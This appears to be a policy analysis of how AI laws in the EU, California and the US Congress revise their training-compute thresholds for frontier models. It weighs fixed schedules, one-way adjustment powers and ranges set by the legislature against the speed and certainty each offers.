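The EU updates its compute threshold through delegated acts, which are legal measures that the Commission adopts under a power granted in the original law. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission consults experts from the member states before adopting the act. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. They can reject the change but not rewrite it.

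California's Department of Technology can only make recommendations, the first of which are due by 1 January 2027. It must advise on how to define three terms so that "frontier model" fits models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" fits companies that are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" fits those with ample resources.

These aims support different changes. Keeping the law to the frontier is a reason to raise the compute threshold, since 10^26 FLOP is now well below the largest known run. Reaching every well-resourced developer is a reason to add a spending test. Neither aim directly requires covering cheap but dangerous models, although the department must also consider scientific evidence. A recommendation confined to the frontier could leave such models out.

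A recommendation made on 1 January 2027 would then need an ordinary bill. Legislators would normally pass it by September, the governor would have until October to sign it, and it would take effect on 1 January 2028. A two-thirds vote could bring it into force sooner. Any change would also mean that California's figures no longer matched those of New York and Illinois, which have written them into their own laws and would have to amend them separately. CSIS notes that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts share the same core priorities, so the number of laws to amend could grow.

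The FRONTIER Act lets a single official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, after public notice and comment, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The summary mentions no power to lower them. The bill sets a 180-day deadline for three other sets of rules, including one defining when a modified model counts as new, but no deadline for reviewing the thresholds.

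There is a reasonable case for letting officials raise a threshold but not lower it. Raising a threshold frees companies from duties, while lowering it imposes duties on companies that Congress chose to leave out. Many legislators would want to make that decision themselves. The restriction also reassures small developers that no official can extend the law to them between elections.

The compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, so dangerous models could appear further down the industry. The official could respond to growth at the top but not to these models. Emergency orders wouldn't cover them either, because such orders apply only to frontier developers. The states probably couldn't act, since the bill would bar them from imposing new obligations on AI developers in the same areas, which would leave only Congress able to respond.

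Read literally, the bill might not even let the official undo a mistaken increase, though agencies can normally repeal their own rules. Trahan has since revised the bill, and a simple addition would let the official lower the compute threshold within limits set by Congress.

*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's October draft. It calls the draft "remarkably rigid" because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With state laws set aside, stronger rules would need another act of Congress. Hashim is criticizing the duties rather than the coverage test, but a fixed threshold with no state alternative would have the same weakness. The June framework at least called for an annual review of who is covered, with safeguards against "overbroad discretion".

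### Speed against certainty

If revising a threshold takes too long, the new one will be out of date by the time it takes effect. If the largest training runs grow by a factor of g each year and a revision takes d years, they will have grown by a factor of g^d before the new threshold applies. At fivefold annual growth, that factor is 2.2 for a six-month revision and about 11 for the year and a half that the Department of Transportation takes on average to make a rule. After the longer delay, a threshold meant to be a fifth of the largest run would be about a fifty-fifth of it.

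Changing the threshold too quickly also causes problems. Suppose a developer plans a four-month run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, expecting to stay under a threshold of 10^26, and regulators cut the threshold to 5 × 10^25 halfway through. The developer must either stop early or take on duties it did not plan for, including some it should already have been meeting, such as protecting the weights during training. Regulators can avoid this by applying a lower threshold only to runs that start after a notice period, but some developers would then rush to start before the deadline.

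Legislators could get both speed and certainty by writing a schedule into the law. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP that rose fivefold each year would reach 2.5 × 10^27 after two years, and every company would know the figure in advance. But the forecast behind the schedule could be wrong. If the largest training run started at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and only doubled each year, it would reach 2 × 10^27 after two years, and the law would cover no new models. This is a real possibility, since Grok 4 used barely more compute than Grok-3. A schedule also would not adjust if a cheap new method made small models dangerous.

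Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the wider difficulty an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench a bad policy and waiting for evidence can leave people exposed. For thresholds, the right balance depends on the duty they trigger. If companies above the threshold must publish a short report, an official can change it quickly, because a mistake does little harm and is easy to correct. If they must pay for continuous outside inspection, they have a better claim to a long notice period and a chance to contest the change. The FRONTIER Act uses the same procedure for every tier.

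A middle course is to let an official move the threshold within a range set by the legislature, for example between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, and require new legislation to go outside it. The official could then raise or lower the threshold within months, and a developer far below 10^25 FLOP would know that it would stay exempt unless the legislature changed the range. The range would need revising every few years, though less often than the threshold.

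LawAI recommends stating the law's purpose in its text, reviewing definitions periodically, and giving the power to update them to a body with the necessary information and expertise. The companies just below the threshold matter most to a revision, but information about them is hard to get. SB 53 doesn't require them to report anything to the state, so California's Department of Technology must rely on public estimates and voluntary comments to judge what a lower threshold would cover. The EU is better placed because its basic duties begin at around 10^23 FLOP and the Commission can request documents from developers above that level. A state could get much of the same benefit by requiring a one-page annual notice from anyone who trains a model above 10^24 FLOP.
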